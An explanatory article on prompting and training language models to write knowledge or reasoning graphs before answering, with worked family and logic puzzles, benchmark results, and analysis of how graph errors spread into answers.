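# Having a language model write a knowledge graph before it answers: gains, failures and the spread of errors

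## What it means to write a graph before answering

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text so far. It can answer a question straight away, or write notes first and then answer with the notes in view. The notes can be a graph, which lists the people, things or steps in the problem and the connections between them. An *intermediate graph* is a graph that a model writes after reading a question and before answering it.

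Researchers mostly try writing a graph first on questions that require the model to combine facts from different parts of a text. A small family puzzle shows how it works. Ana is Ben's mother. Ben and Carla are full siblings. Carla is Dev's mother. What is Ana to Dev?

Ana is Dev's grandmother, though no sentence states it. Working out unstated family relations is a classic exercise in machine reasoning, and *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems. Each question is a short story about an invented family, and the system must name the relation between two members. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example, but crowdworkers with limited time got only 40 to 50% right when they had to combine more than three facts.

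### The same puzzle as text, as facts and as steps

In ordinary text, the reasoning might read, "Ana is Ben's mother. Carla is Ben's full sister, so Ana is Carla's mother too. Carla is Dev's mother, so Ana is Dev's grandmother." In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps in natural language that leads to the answer. The chain makes the order of the steps explicit but is much vaguer about what each step depends on. The word "so" indicates that something earlier supports the claim, but not which sentence. This matters little with three sentences, but in a solution of sixty steps the reader has to search for the support.

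The facts of the puzzle also fit into three short lines:

- (Ana, mother of, Ben)
- (Ben, full sibling of, Carla)
- (Carla, mother of, Dev)

Each line is a *triple*, one fact written as subject, relation, object. The people are the *nodes* of the graph and the relations are its *links*, which computer scientists usually call edges. A graph whose nodes are people, things or events is an *entity graph*. It matches the simplest definition of a knowledge graph in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), where nodes represent entities and edges represent relationships between them.

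Getting from Ana to Dev means following three links, so the puzzle has three *hops*. The facts needed for the answer form the *answer path*, which here includes all three triples. If the story also mentioned that Ben once went fishing with an uncle, the graph would gain a node and a link, but the answer path would stay the same. Sinha and colleagues deliberately add such distractors to some of their stories.

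An entity graph states explicitly how entities are related, and the wording of a relation can change which conclusions follow. "Full sibling" guarantees that Ben and Carla share a mother. If the model had written only "sibling", they might share just a father, and Ana might not be Dev's grandmother. The three triples do not include the steps of the inference, such as the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother or the intermediate conclusion that Ana is Carla's mother.

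A *reasoning graph* has room for that conclusion. Its nodes are premises, sub-questions or steps, and its links record which step depends on which.

| Step | Sub-question | Answer | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is Ben's mother? | Ana | the text |
| 2 | Who is Ben's full sibling? | Carla | the text |
| 3 | Who is Carla's mother? | Ana | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Who is Dev's mother? | Carla | the text |
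| 5 | What is Ana to Dev? | grandmother | steps 3 and 4 |

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) uses nodes much like these rows. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and pointers to the paragraphs that support it. A link means that one step directly needs another's answer. An arrow from step 1 to step 5 would therefore be a mistaken shortcut, because the fact that Ana is Ben's mother bears on the final question only through step 3.

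Steps 3 and 5 each combine two lines of reasoning. In *From Chains to Graphs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason for preferring graphs to running text, since real problems often contain sub-problems that can be solved in parallel. In one of their examples, the model works out the release date of the first iPhone in one branch and that of the first Harry Potter film in another, then uses both dates to reach the answer.

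A reasoning graph has to be a *directed acyclic graph*, meaning that every link has a direction and no path along the links returns to its starting point. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) ties this to the way models write. A loop would make some step depend on a later one, but the model can use only the prompt and the earlier steps. Entity graphs can contain loops. For example, (Ben, full sibling of, Carla) and (Carla, full sibling of, Ben) form a loop, and both are true.

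A graph can have features of both kinds. In *Graph Elicitation for Guiding Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Park, Patel and colleagues, 2023), the model writes triples with blanks in them. The question "Who is the spouse of the director of film The Golden Calf?" becomes (The Golden Calf, director, #1) and (#1, spouse, #2). The model turns the first triple into a sub-question, finds the name Millard Webb, and writes it into both triples. It needs that name before it can turn the second triple into a question. The triples describe people and films, as in an entity graph, but the shared blank also determines the order of the steps.

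### Whose graph, and when

"Knowledge graph" more often refers to a large ready-made store of facts, such as the one Google announced under that name in 2012. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues (2025) gave models four commands for looking things up in such a store, including one that finds the node closest to a phrase and one that lists a node's neighbours. The model could use these commands at every step of its reasoning.

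An intermediate graph starts out empty, and the model fills it in for the question at hand. Cheng, Willke and colleagues (2024) chose this approach in *Structure Guided Prompt* because ready-made graphs cost a lot to build and maintain and can overwhelm a model with irrelevant facts. They also believed that a passage usually contains enough information to answer questions about it. A ready-made graph is compiled before the question comes up, so its errors don't depend on how the model reads the passage. With an intermediate graph, the same model reads the passage and writes the graph, so its misreadings end up in the graph.

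A model's notes can influence its answer only if they come first, because the model writes in sequence. Wei and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems by prompting models with worked examples that put the reasoning after the answer. The models did about as well as they did with no reasoning.

A graph drawn after the answer can still help a reader. *Vis-CoT* (2025) converts a finished chain of thought into a diagram that a user can inspect and alter, though an ordinary chain becomes a single row of nodes. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) recovers more structure by asking a model to find the premises of each step in a finished solution, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. The result is a proper reasoning graph, but it played no part in producing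 the answer.

Even after writing the graph, a model can usually still read the original story and may answer from that instead. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a reasoning graph as an output of the model and do not claim that it reveals the model's hidden reasoning. How far the answer relies on the graph depends largely on whether the graph is only context in the prompt or a fixed procedure computes the answer from it.

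### Build, check, answer

Working with an intermediate graph involves three stages. In the *build* stage, the model turns the question and its text into nodes and links. In the *check* stage, the same model, another model or an ordinary program looks for faults and has them repaired. In the *answer* stage, the model or a program uses the graph to reach a conclusion.

Some methods skip the middle stage of checking the graph. Cheng and colleagues prompt the model to extract the facts from each sentence, then start at one of the two people in the question and work towards the other. In one of their stories, Seth is Christian's son, Christian has a brother Jonathan, Jonathan has a sister Ruth, Ruth has a daughter Stephanie, and Stephanie has a brother Jeremy. The model combines these links one at a time: Seth's father's brother is his uncle, his uncle's sister is his aunt, his aunt's daughter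 is his cousin, and his cousin's brother is also his cousin. The prompt has no step for checking whether the five facts were right. By contrast, *Reasoning with Graphs* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2025) alternates between building and checking until the graph passes or the method reaches a limit on rounds.

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022. The early graph-prompting papers followed, from Park and colleagues in November 2023 and Cheng and colleagues in February 2024. Both groups prompted existing models, including GPT-3.5, and their scores are now only of historical interest, though their procedures have held up better. By 2026, Chen and colleagues were training a model to write a reasoning graph before every answer, instead of requesting one in the prompt.

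### Measuring a graph against a reference

To identify mistakes in a graph, researchers compare it with a *gold graph*, the reference graph that a benchmark's authors treat as correct. Liu and colleagues take many of their gold graphs from the benchmark in *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). *MuSiQue* joins single-hop questions into about 25,000 longer ones of two to four hops, so each question's reasoning graph existed before the question did. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins a question about who that president was (Sam Nujoma) to one about who succeeded Nujoma (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The graphs come in six shapes, from two steps in a row to four steps with branches that merge.

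Trivedi and colleagues also wanted every link to be necessary, so they hid the answer to the earlier question and discarded pairs in which a trained model could still answer the later one. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*, which is about 0.66 for four hops at 0.9 per hop. A model that skips to the last hop and guesses may succeed with a probability that does not shrink as the question gets longer. On a benchmark that allows this shortcut, a right answer is poor evidence that the model followed the path.

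A *construction error* is a missing, invented or wrong node, link or value in the intermediate graph, such as an omitted step, a wrong link between two steps, or a wrong name in a node. The usual score for how well the model's graph matches the gold graph is *F1*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the model's links that also appear in the gold graph, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the gold graph's links that the model wrote. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and ranges from 0 to 1.

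Suppose the five-step table above is the gold graph for the family puzzle, with links from step 1 to 3, 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 4 to 5. A model that omits the link from 2 to 3 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of about 0.86. This score is fairly high even though the missing link connects step 3 to the fact that Ben and Carla are siblings, which is the only reason to think that Ana is Carla's mother. Conversely, a model might solve the puzzle soundly using different sub-questions and lose marks because its graph differs from the gold graph.

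### Why write one, and how it can mislead

Writing a graph before answering may improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a reasoning graph first, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 43.29% to 61.03%. The training used about 10,000 examples with graphs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so some of the gain may come from practice on those examples rather than from writing a graph first.

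The other promised benefit is reasoning that people can inspect. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they granted that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Links between steps should make inspection easier, because they let a reader trace a bad conclusion back to its source. If the model misreads the puzzle and records Carla as Dev's full sister, it will infer that Carla's mother, Ana, is also Dev's mother. That inference is valid, so a reader who checks only that step will miss the mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step that rests on a false premise an *accumulation error*. They found that models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when the models checked each step against its own premises.

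In the same example, one wrong triple was enough to spoil everything built on it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) measures this effect on CLUTRR's family stories, using a language model to read the relations out of each story and a small trained network to chain them together. When the network received the correct graph, it was right on 1,039 of 1,048 stories. In the nine it missed, the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relations. When the network took the language model's readings as settled facts, it was right on 34.6% of stories, barely better than the 33.3% the language model achieved by reasoning alone in ordinary text.

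The language model had read 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story does not relate. Each invented relation spread to other pairs with nothing to outweigh it. Accuracy rose to 56.5% when the network weighted each relation by the language model's confidence in it and chose the best-supported derivation. The language model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would presumably invent fewer relations.

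## Building a graph from the text of the question

Before a model can build a graph for a question, someone has to decide what its nodes and links represent. The model then writes down the facts in the text and adds facts that the text only implies. Han and colleagues, whose method alternates between building the graph and checking it, published several graphs that GPT-4o wrote. One appears to be wrong, yet it passed the model's own check and led to the right answer.

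### Choosing the nodes and relations

For the puzzle about Ana and Dev the choice is easy, because people are natural nodes and family ties are natural relations. With other questions, a bad choice is more likely. Han and colleagues give an example from AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. A maintenance company sets response times of one, two or three days for three clients, with separate targets for website and voicemail requests. GPT-4o made each of the six targets a node and used "shorter than" and "no longer than" as relations.

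The question supposes that one client, Truvest, has a shorter target for its website than for its voicemail, and asks what must then be true. In GPT-4o's graph, the website target of another client, Solide, is shorter than Truvest's website target, which is shorter than Truvest's voicemail target. Targets can only be one, two or three days, so Solide's website target must be one day. But the graph has no node or link for this limit, so nobody could derive the answer from the graph alone. GPT-4o still had the original text and chose the right option, though its explanation showed only that one day was possible.

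A model that is free to invent relation names also tends to use several for the same relation. In *LEC-KG* (2026), free extraction from reports on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals produced over 200 relation names, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same spatial relation. To merge them into 89 types, a language model grouped similar names, and people checked the groups. Without this merging, a search that followed only "locatedIn" links would have missed the facts under the other two names.

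Fixing the list of entity and relation types in advance makes graphs more precise and consistent but less flexible, according to the survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025). Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, compared a fixed list of seven entity types and six relation types with an open scheme, using three documents on AI risk. Under the open scheme, the model made up its own labels but could see the ones it had already used and was encouraged to reuse them. Across 42 questions and five models, the open scheme generally did as well as the fixed list or better, though the fixed list did slightly better for one model. The models built these graphs from whole documents before any question arrived, so the result applies to intermediate graphs only by analogy.

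The size of a node also matters. Baldwin and Ghanavati found that models sometimes put several items from a legal annex into a single node's description, then gave incomplete answers when asked for the list. Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Graph Reasoning, avoids this by allowing only one subject and one predicate per node.

Defining the entity and relation types, instead of just naming them, also helps. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), every model tested extracted entities better when the prompt described each entity type. Describing the relations, including which entity types each one connects, improved relation extraction. For a single question, a reasonable starting point is probably a short list of defined relations that the model can add to when the text contains others.

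### The loop of building and verifying

Han and colleagues use three prompts for logic puzzles:

1. They ask the model to build a knowledge graph from the text and the question.
2. They ask it to define each relationship in the text and check every requirement. If the graph passes, the model writes YES. Otherwise it infers the missing nodes and relations, writes out a new graph, and gets the same prompt again.
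3. They ask for an answer "based on the latest graph and context".

They allow at most five rounds of the second prompt, and the model can still read the puzzle when it answers.

A card puzzle from LogiQA, another set of logic questions, illustrates the loop. Four people take two cards each from a set numbered 1 to 9. A's cards add up to 10, B's differ by 1, C's multiply to 24, and one of D's cards is three times the other. The task is to find the card left over. GPT-4o linked each person to two cards and revised the graph twice.

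| Version | A | B | C | D | Cards with two owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial graph | 1, 9 | 7, 8 | 4, 6 | 3, 9 | 9 |
| First revision | 1, 9 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 2, 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Second revision | 1, 9 | 4, 5 | 3, 8 | 2, 6 | none |

The first revision removed one clash and created two more. The second satisfied every condition and left card 7, which is the right answer because no other deal works. Checking whether a card has two owners is easy, and an ordinary program could do it just as well.

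Han and colleagues change the prompts for questions that draw on several paragraphs. The model extracts only what bears on the question, to keep the graph small, and then checks whether the graph includes all the related entities and relations. For the family stories of CLUTRR, it writes each relation in both directions and, if the graph is not yet sufficient, infers as many missing relations as it can. These checks test whether the graph is complete, so a graph with a false link can pass them, and a model trying to fill a gap may even add one.

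That seems to have happened with one four-hop question from MuSiQue, which asks for the population rank of a certain city in the country that won a rugby sevens tournament in Las Vegas. GPT-4o's first graph listed Bermuda as a participant in the tournament but included no winner. After one round of revision, the graph listed Bermuda as the winner. GPT-4o then answered "12th", which in the same graph is Jacksonville's rank in the United States. So either the graph had the wrong winner or the answer gave a rank in the wrong country.

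### How many cousins does Alice's sister have?

The main worked example is AIW+, a family puzzle from the paper *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of puzzles designed to expose weak reasoning. The basic puzzle, AIW, gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, but many models of the time left Alice out. AIW+ extends the family to aunts, uncles and cousins.

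In the version that Han and colleagues work through, Alice has three sisters. Her mother has a sister with no children, and this aunt has two brothers and seven nephews and nieces. Alice's father has a brother with one son and five nephews and nieces. Alice's parents have no other children. How many cousins does Alice's sister have?

On the mother's side, the aunt's nephews and nieces are the children of her brothers and of Alice's mother. Alice and her sisters make up four of the seven. The other 7 − 4 = 3 must be children of the two brothers, so they are Alice's cousins, and the aunt adds none.

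The father's side is harder. Alice and her sisters are four of the uncle's five nephews and nieces, which leaves 5 − 4 = 1. The fifth must be the child of another, unmentioned sibling of Alice's father, because the uncle's own son is not his nephew. Together with the uncle's son, that makes two cousins on the father's side and 3 + 2 = 5 in all.

Nezhurina and colleagues give a general formula. If Alice has *M* sisters and *N* brothers, her mother's sister has *X* nephews and nieces, and her father's brother has *Y* nephews and nieces and *K* children, the number of cousins is

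*C* = (*X* − (*M* + *N* + 1)) + (*Y* − (*M* + *N* + 1) + *K*).

With *M* = 3, *N* = 0, *X* = 7, *Y* = 5 and *K* = 1, this gives (7 − 4) + (5 − 4 + 1) = 5.

The calculation counts only nephews and nieces by blood and depends on knowing all of Alice's siblings. If she had an unmentioned brother, there would be two cousins on her mother's side and one on her father's, for a total of three. Han and colleagues ruled this out by adding the sentence about Alice's parents having no other children. Their version is still harder in one respect than the later wording by Nezhurina and colleagues, because the solver has to infer both a missing cousin and a missing aunt or uncle. In the later wording, Alice's father also has two sisters, one of whom could be the parent of the unexplained nephew or niece.

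### Checking GPT-4o's graph link by link

Han and colleagues published GPT-4o's graph for this puzzle at each stage. The table below compares its links with the text.

| Stage | Links in the graph | Comparison with the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Initial graph | Each parent to Alice and her three sisters | Correct |
| Initial graph | Mother to her sister and two brothers | Correct |
| Initial graph | Father to his brother, and that brother to his son | Correct |
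| First round | One maternal uncle to two cousins, the other to one | The total of three is correct, but the split is a guess |
| Second round | The paternal uncle's wife to a nephew or niece | The puzzle mentions no wife |
| Third round | The paternal uncle to a second cousin | Apparently wrong |

The guess in the first round is harmless. The text does not specify how many children each maternal uncle has, but the total is three however the children are divided among them.

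The error is on the father's side. In the second round, GPT-4o detected that a nephew or niece was missing and attached one to the uncle's wife. Han and colleagues write that the third round corrected an incorrect relation from the second. The new link runs from the uncle to a "Paternal Cousin 2", with a note that this is meant to satisfy the nephew and niece count. In the initial graph, the same kind of link connects the uncle to his son. If it means the same here, the new link gives the uncle a second child, who is not his nephew or niece, so he still has only four nephews and nieces.

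The published links are pairs of names with no stated relation, so a more charitable reading is that the last one means "uncle of" instead of "father of". Even then, GPT-4o's graph lacks the cousin's real parent, because a second sibling of Alice's father never appears at any stage. When Han and colleagues later filled in the puzzle's missing facts by hand, they added this parent by giving Alice's father another brother with one son.

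GPT-4o still marked the graph as passed and correctly answered five. The mistake didn't change the answer because the children of any of her father's siblings are Alice's cousins. If the question had been how many children the uncle has, the same graph would have given two instead of one. A benchmark that scores only final answers counts this as a success, but a person can find the error in a minute by reading the graph and counting the uncle's nephews and nieces.

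GPT-4o's ordinary chain of thought on the same puzzle contains a very similar confusion. The model correctly found three cousins on the mother's side, then inferred one more nephew or niece on the father's side. It described this person as a cousin "from her paternal uncle" and also mentioned the uncle's son, but it counted only one paternal cousin and answered four. The graph had the two paternal cousins as separate nodes, which may be why the model counted both when it used the graph, though it was no better at working out who their parents were.

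### How much the graph improved the scores

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 without worked examples in the prompt. They used only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet for the multi-hop benchmarks. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions based on Wikipedia text, and 100 for each of the three lengths in MuSiQue. The table compares chain of thought with the graph method.

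| Benchmark | GPT-4o, chain of thought | GPT-4o, graph | Claude 3 Sonnet, chain of thought | Claude 3 Sonnet, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIW | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| AIW+ | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| LogiQA | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| AR-LSAT | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
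| CLUTRR | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The graph method never does worse than chain of thought here, but its most striking gain is based on very little data. All but one of the AIW+ scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the set has just 17 puzzles. GPT-4o's improvement from 0.24 to 0.53 would then mean nine right answers instead of four. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could explain a good part of it. The one score that doesn't fit, Llama 3.1 70B's 0.45 with the graph, looks like 5 out of 11, so it can't safely be compared with the model's 6 out of 17 for chain of thought. The MuSiQue result deserves more weight because it is based on 300 questions.

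Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored zero on both sets of family puzzles, AIW and AIW+, when it wrote a graph first, slightly below its scores with chain of thought. It probably could not build a usable graph.

Supplying the relation types greatly improved two models' scores on the basic AIW puzzle. When Han and colleagues told the models which sibling relations to use (brother and brother, brother and sister, sister and sister), GPT-4o's score rose from 0.63 to 0.87 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.12 to 0.57, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Part of the gain may come from a hint about the answer rather than from having defined types, since the difficulty of the puzzle is remembering that Alice is her brother's sister, and a list that includes "brother and sister" is a strong reminder.

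On AR-LSAT, building a graph had a small advantage over answering directly when the first graph passed its check, and a larger one when the model needed more rounds. The model decided how many rounds each question got, and harder questions presumably got more, so this difference doesn't show that extra rounds raise accuracy. Measuring the effect of revision would require stopping the loop early on some randomly chosen questions and comparing the answers.

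The loop also uses more computation, which could account for some of the gain. A chain of thought takes one prompt, whereas the graph method takes one to build the graph, up to five to verify and revise it, and one to answer. Han and colleagues tested one other way of using more computation, sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer. GPT-4o scored only 0.06 on AIW+ and 0.35 on AR-LSAT this way, so extra computation in that form was not enough. They did not test a model that revises notes in ordinary text for five rounds, which would have been a closer comparison.

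All of these models date from 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, could already solve nearly all of their AIW+ puzzles that year without a graph prompt, while GPT-4o scored below 0.2.

### Why the graph might help

One of two reasons Han and colleagues give for the gains on multi-hop questions is that a graph removes irrelevant text. In an example from MuSiQue, the model gets 19 paragraphs and has to say when the death penalty ended in a country that, like the country of Eisenhower's vice president, recognised Gaddafi's government early on. GPT-4o reduced the paragraphs to seven triples, which are easier to read. But the model still has to choose between three dates for the end of the death penalty: 1965 for Great Britain, 1973 for Northern Ireland and 1998 for the United Kingdom.

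The other reason is that inferred links shorten the path to the answer. In a CLUTRR story about Christian and Jeff, the model worked out that Ruth is Jeff's parent. Ruth and Jason are Stephanie's parents, so the model inferred that Jason is Jeff's parent too and added that link, which shortened the path from Christian to Jeff from four links to two. The inference holds only if Jeff and Stephanie have the same father, which is likely in such a story but does not follow from the facts.

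If shorter paths were the main benefit, the gain should be greatest where paths are longest. On CLUTRR, Claude 3 Sonnet's gain over chain of thought grows slightly, from 8 percentage points at four hops to 10 at nine, but GPT-4o's falls from 4 points to 1. The evidence for the first reason is somewhat better, since GPT-4o gained more on MuSiQue, with its many paragraphs, than on CLUTRR's short stories, but the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

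Neither reason fits Alice's family well, because the puzzle has hardly any irrelevant text to remove. Han and colleagues suspected that the missing relatives were the real obstacle, and tested this by adding them to the puzzles. In the worked example, they added that one of the mother's brothers has one son and the other has two, and that the father has another brother with one son.

When the text included the missing people, GPT-4o with chain of thought solved 16 of the 17 puzzles, up from 4, and Claude 3 Sonnet solved 9, up from none. With a graph as well, GPT-4o solved all 17 and Claude 3 Sonnet 12. The models improved because they no longer had to infer who was missing, not because they had less to read, since the completed puzzles are longer than the originals. Most of the graph's advantage for GPT-4o disappears once the text supplies those people. But completing the puzzles makes the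 arithmetic easier too. With every cousin in the text, the model only needs to add 1 + 2 + 1 + 1, without the subtractions that made the original puzzle difficult.

### Newer models and a stricter graph

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) uses the Corr2Cause benchmark. Each question describes which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim must be true.

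Suppose A and C are independent, both correlate with B, and no other variables are involved. Then A and C must both cause B. Now suppose instead that A and C correlate but become independent once B is held fixed. The causal chain could run from A through B to C or from C through B to A, or B could cause both, so it does not follow that A causes B.

A graph for such questions therefore needs two types of link, directed where the data determine the direction and undirected where they don't. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which began with a graph of only the statistical connections. Sun and colleagues have the model write a fuller summary in a fixed format, with separate fields for unlinked pairs of variables, directed links and undirected links. For the Qwen models, software blocks any output that breaks the format, though a correctly formatted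 graph can still be wrong. The model then gets its own graph back and checks the claim against it.

With Qwen3.5-27B, F1 on the questions whose answer is yes rose from 0.775 to 0.865 with the graph, averaged over three runs. The baseline had detailed instructions for the same causal analysis but answered in a single turn. Sun and colleagues also ran a test that was missing for the family puzzles, in which the model wrote its analysis as ordinary text and then answered in a second turn. In a single run, this scored 0.68, against 0.73 for answering in one turn and 0.86 with the graph, so an extra turn alone was not enough to produce the gain. The gain was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, which already did well and went from 0.85 to 0.89.

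When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's graphs with correct ones on a subset of the questions, most of the remaining errors disappeared. Often the model had failed to produce a usable graph. But on CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relations, accuracy stayed low even with correct graphs, because the model had trouble combining the relations in them.

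## Adding facts from memory, search and tool calls

The puzzle about Alice's family states or implies every fact needed to solve it, but many questions don't. To answer "In which town was the sculptor of the memorial on Heinrich Heine's grave born?", the model has to find the sculptor and the town elsewhere. It can recall them from its training, search for them, or call a *tool*, which is any program it can run, such as a web browser or a calculator.

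Mistakes are harder to spot when the graph includes facts that aren't in the prompt. A reader could check GPT-4o's graph of Alice's family just by comparing it with the puzzle. A fact that the model recalls comes with no text to check it against, and a fact from a search can be checked against its source only if someone saved the page.

### Growing a graph from the question

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, combine memory and search in one graph. One of their examples asks which play lies behind Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*, and mentions in passing that Dag Achatz transcribed the dances for piano. The method has four stages:

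1. **Seed graph.** The model lists the entities in the question (Achatz, Bernstein and the dances) and any relations between them.
2. **Expansion from memory.** The model picks the entities that are unclear and crucial to the question. For each one it names relations that would help and fills in the other end from memory. Here it writes (Symphonic Dances, is from, West Side Story). It can go up to three links out from the question.
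3. **Search.** The model picks one triple and decides either to correct it or to add to it. Software turns the triple into a search of Wikipedia and Google and returns the three paragraphs that match best. In the example, this adds (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet). The model gets five such steps.
4. **Answer.** The model looks for a single answer in the graph and finds *Romeo and Juliet*.

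In this example, the model's memory was right but incomplete. Without the search, the path would have ended at *West Side Story*, one hop too early.

The expansion prompt requires the model to be as specific as it can, writing "Fogg", for instance, rather than "Specific Winner's Surname". Park and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately left blanks in their triples until the model had found the missing name. Requiring specific names keeps useless nodes out of the graph, but it leaves the model no way to record that it doesn't know a name, which seems likely to encourage made-up ones.

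### Repairing a wrong sculptor

Suppose the model tries the question about Heine's grave and writes two triples from memory:

- (memorial on Heine's grave, sculptor, Bertel Thorvaldsen)
- (Bertel Thorvaldsen, born in, Copenhagen)

The triple about Copenhagen is true, but the graph names the wrong sculptor. Louis Hasselriis, another Dane, made the memorial, and he was born in Hillerød. A model that followed this graph would answer "Copenhagen", and anyone who checked only Thorvaldsen's birthplace would miss the error.

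Under Wu and colleagues' procedure, the repair takes two of the five search steps. The correction prompt returns exactly one triple, so the model can replace Thorvaldsen with Hasselriis but can't add Hasselriis's birthplace in the same step. The graph still has the triple about Copenhagen, and the model needs another step to add (Louis Hasselriis, born in, Hillerød). If it uses its remaining steps on other triples, Copenhagen stays the only birthplace in the graph.

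The model also chooses which triples to look up, so it may never check a false triple that it has high confidence in. When a search finds nothing better, the prompt lets the model return the triple unchanged, so a triple that the search confirmed can look the same as one that the search could neither confirm nor correct.

The model has only five steps, so it matters which triples it searches for. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) found that outside documents help with some repairs much more than with others. For example, a list of network points may state what a sensor measures, but a connection drawn in a schematic is harder to recover because the model has to interpret the drawing. The paper therefore uses a separate rule, trained on how much searching helped in earlier cases, to decide when to search.

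### What the search added

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. ComplexWebQuestions has multi-hop questions written for a ready-made knowledge graph. HotpotQA normally comes with Wikipedia paragraphs, but here the models got only the questions. SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. The comparison with other methods used one model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4o mini graded the answers to ComplexWebQuestions and HotpotQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

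| Method | Source of facts | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Memory | 64.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 |
| Graph | Memory | 68.1 | 48.3 | 14.1 |
| Text search | Memory and Wikipedia | 61.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| Graph with search | Memory, Wikipedia and Google | 68.7 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

Writing the graph from memory scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than chain of thought. Adding search made a large difference on SimpleQA but little on ComplexWebQuestions, where the model already did fairly well from memory. Two earlier methods that use ready-made graphs, Think-on-Graph and Generate-on-Graph, came within three points of the full method on ComplexWebQuestions but scored less than 11% on SimpleQA.

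The graph method beat text search by 20 points on SimpleQA, but it used Google as well as Wikipedia, while the text-search baseline used only Wikipedia. Many SimpleQA questions are about obscure details, so the wider search could account for much of the difference. A fairer test would give both methods the same search results.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often the graph contained the right answer, with and without search. On SimpleQA, search raised this share by 22 to 32 percentage points for all five models they tested. But the models did not always give the right answer when the graph contained it.

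| Model, on SimpleQA | Right answer in graph, memory only | Right answer in graph, with search | Accuracy, memory only | Accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 48.1% | 24.9% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 24.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.3% | 41.2% | 14.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 37.5% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 49.4% | 25.3% | 23.5% |

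Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception. Search more than doubled the share of its graphs that contained the right answer, but its accuracy fell slightly. These figures imply that for at least a quarter of the questions, Gemini didn't give the right answer even though it was in the graph. The model is prompted to find the answer in the graph, but it still has to choose among the nodes and can choose the wrong one.

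That choice may get harder as the graph grows. On HotpotQA, questions with more hops led to larger graphs and lower accuracy, and Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the extra candidates. But questions with more hops are harder for any method, so the size of the graph may not be the cause.

### An agent that keeps its results in a graph

Finding an answer inside a video or a spreadsheet takes more than five searches and a few paragraphs, so researchers use an *agent*, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has a program carry it out, and receives the result before choosing again. *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2025) presents KGoT, an agent that stores what it learns in a graph. KGoT can browse the web, run Python code, inspect images and read transcripts.

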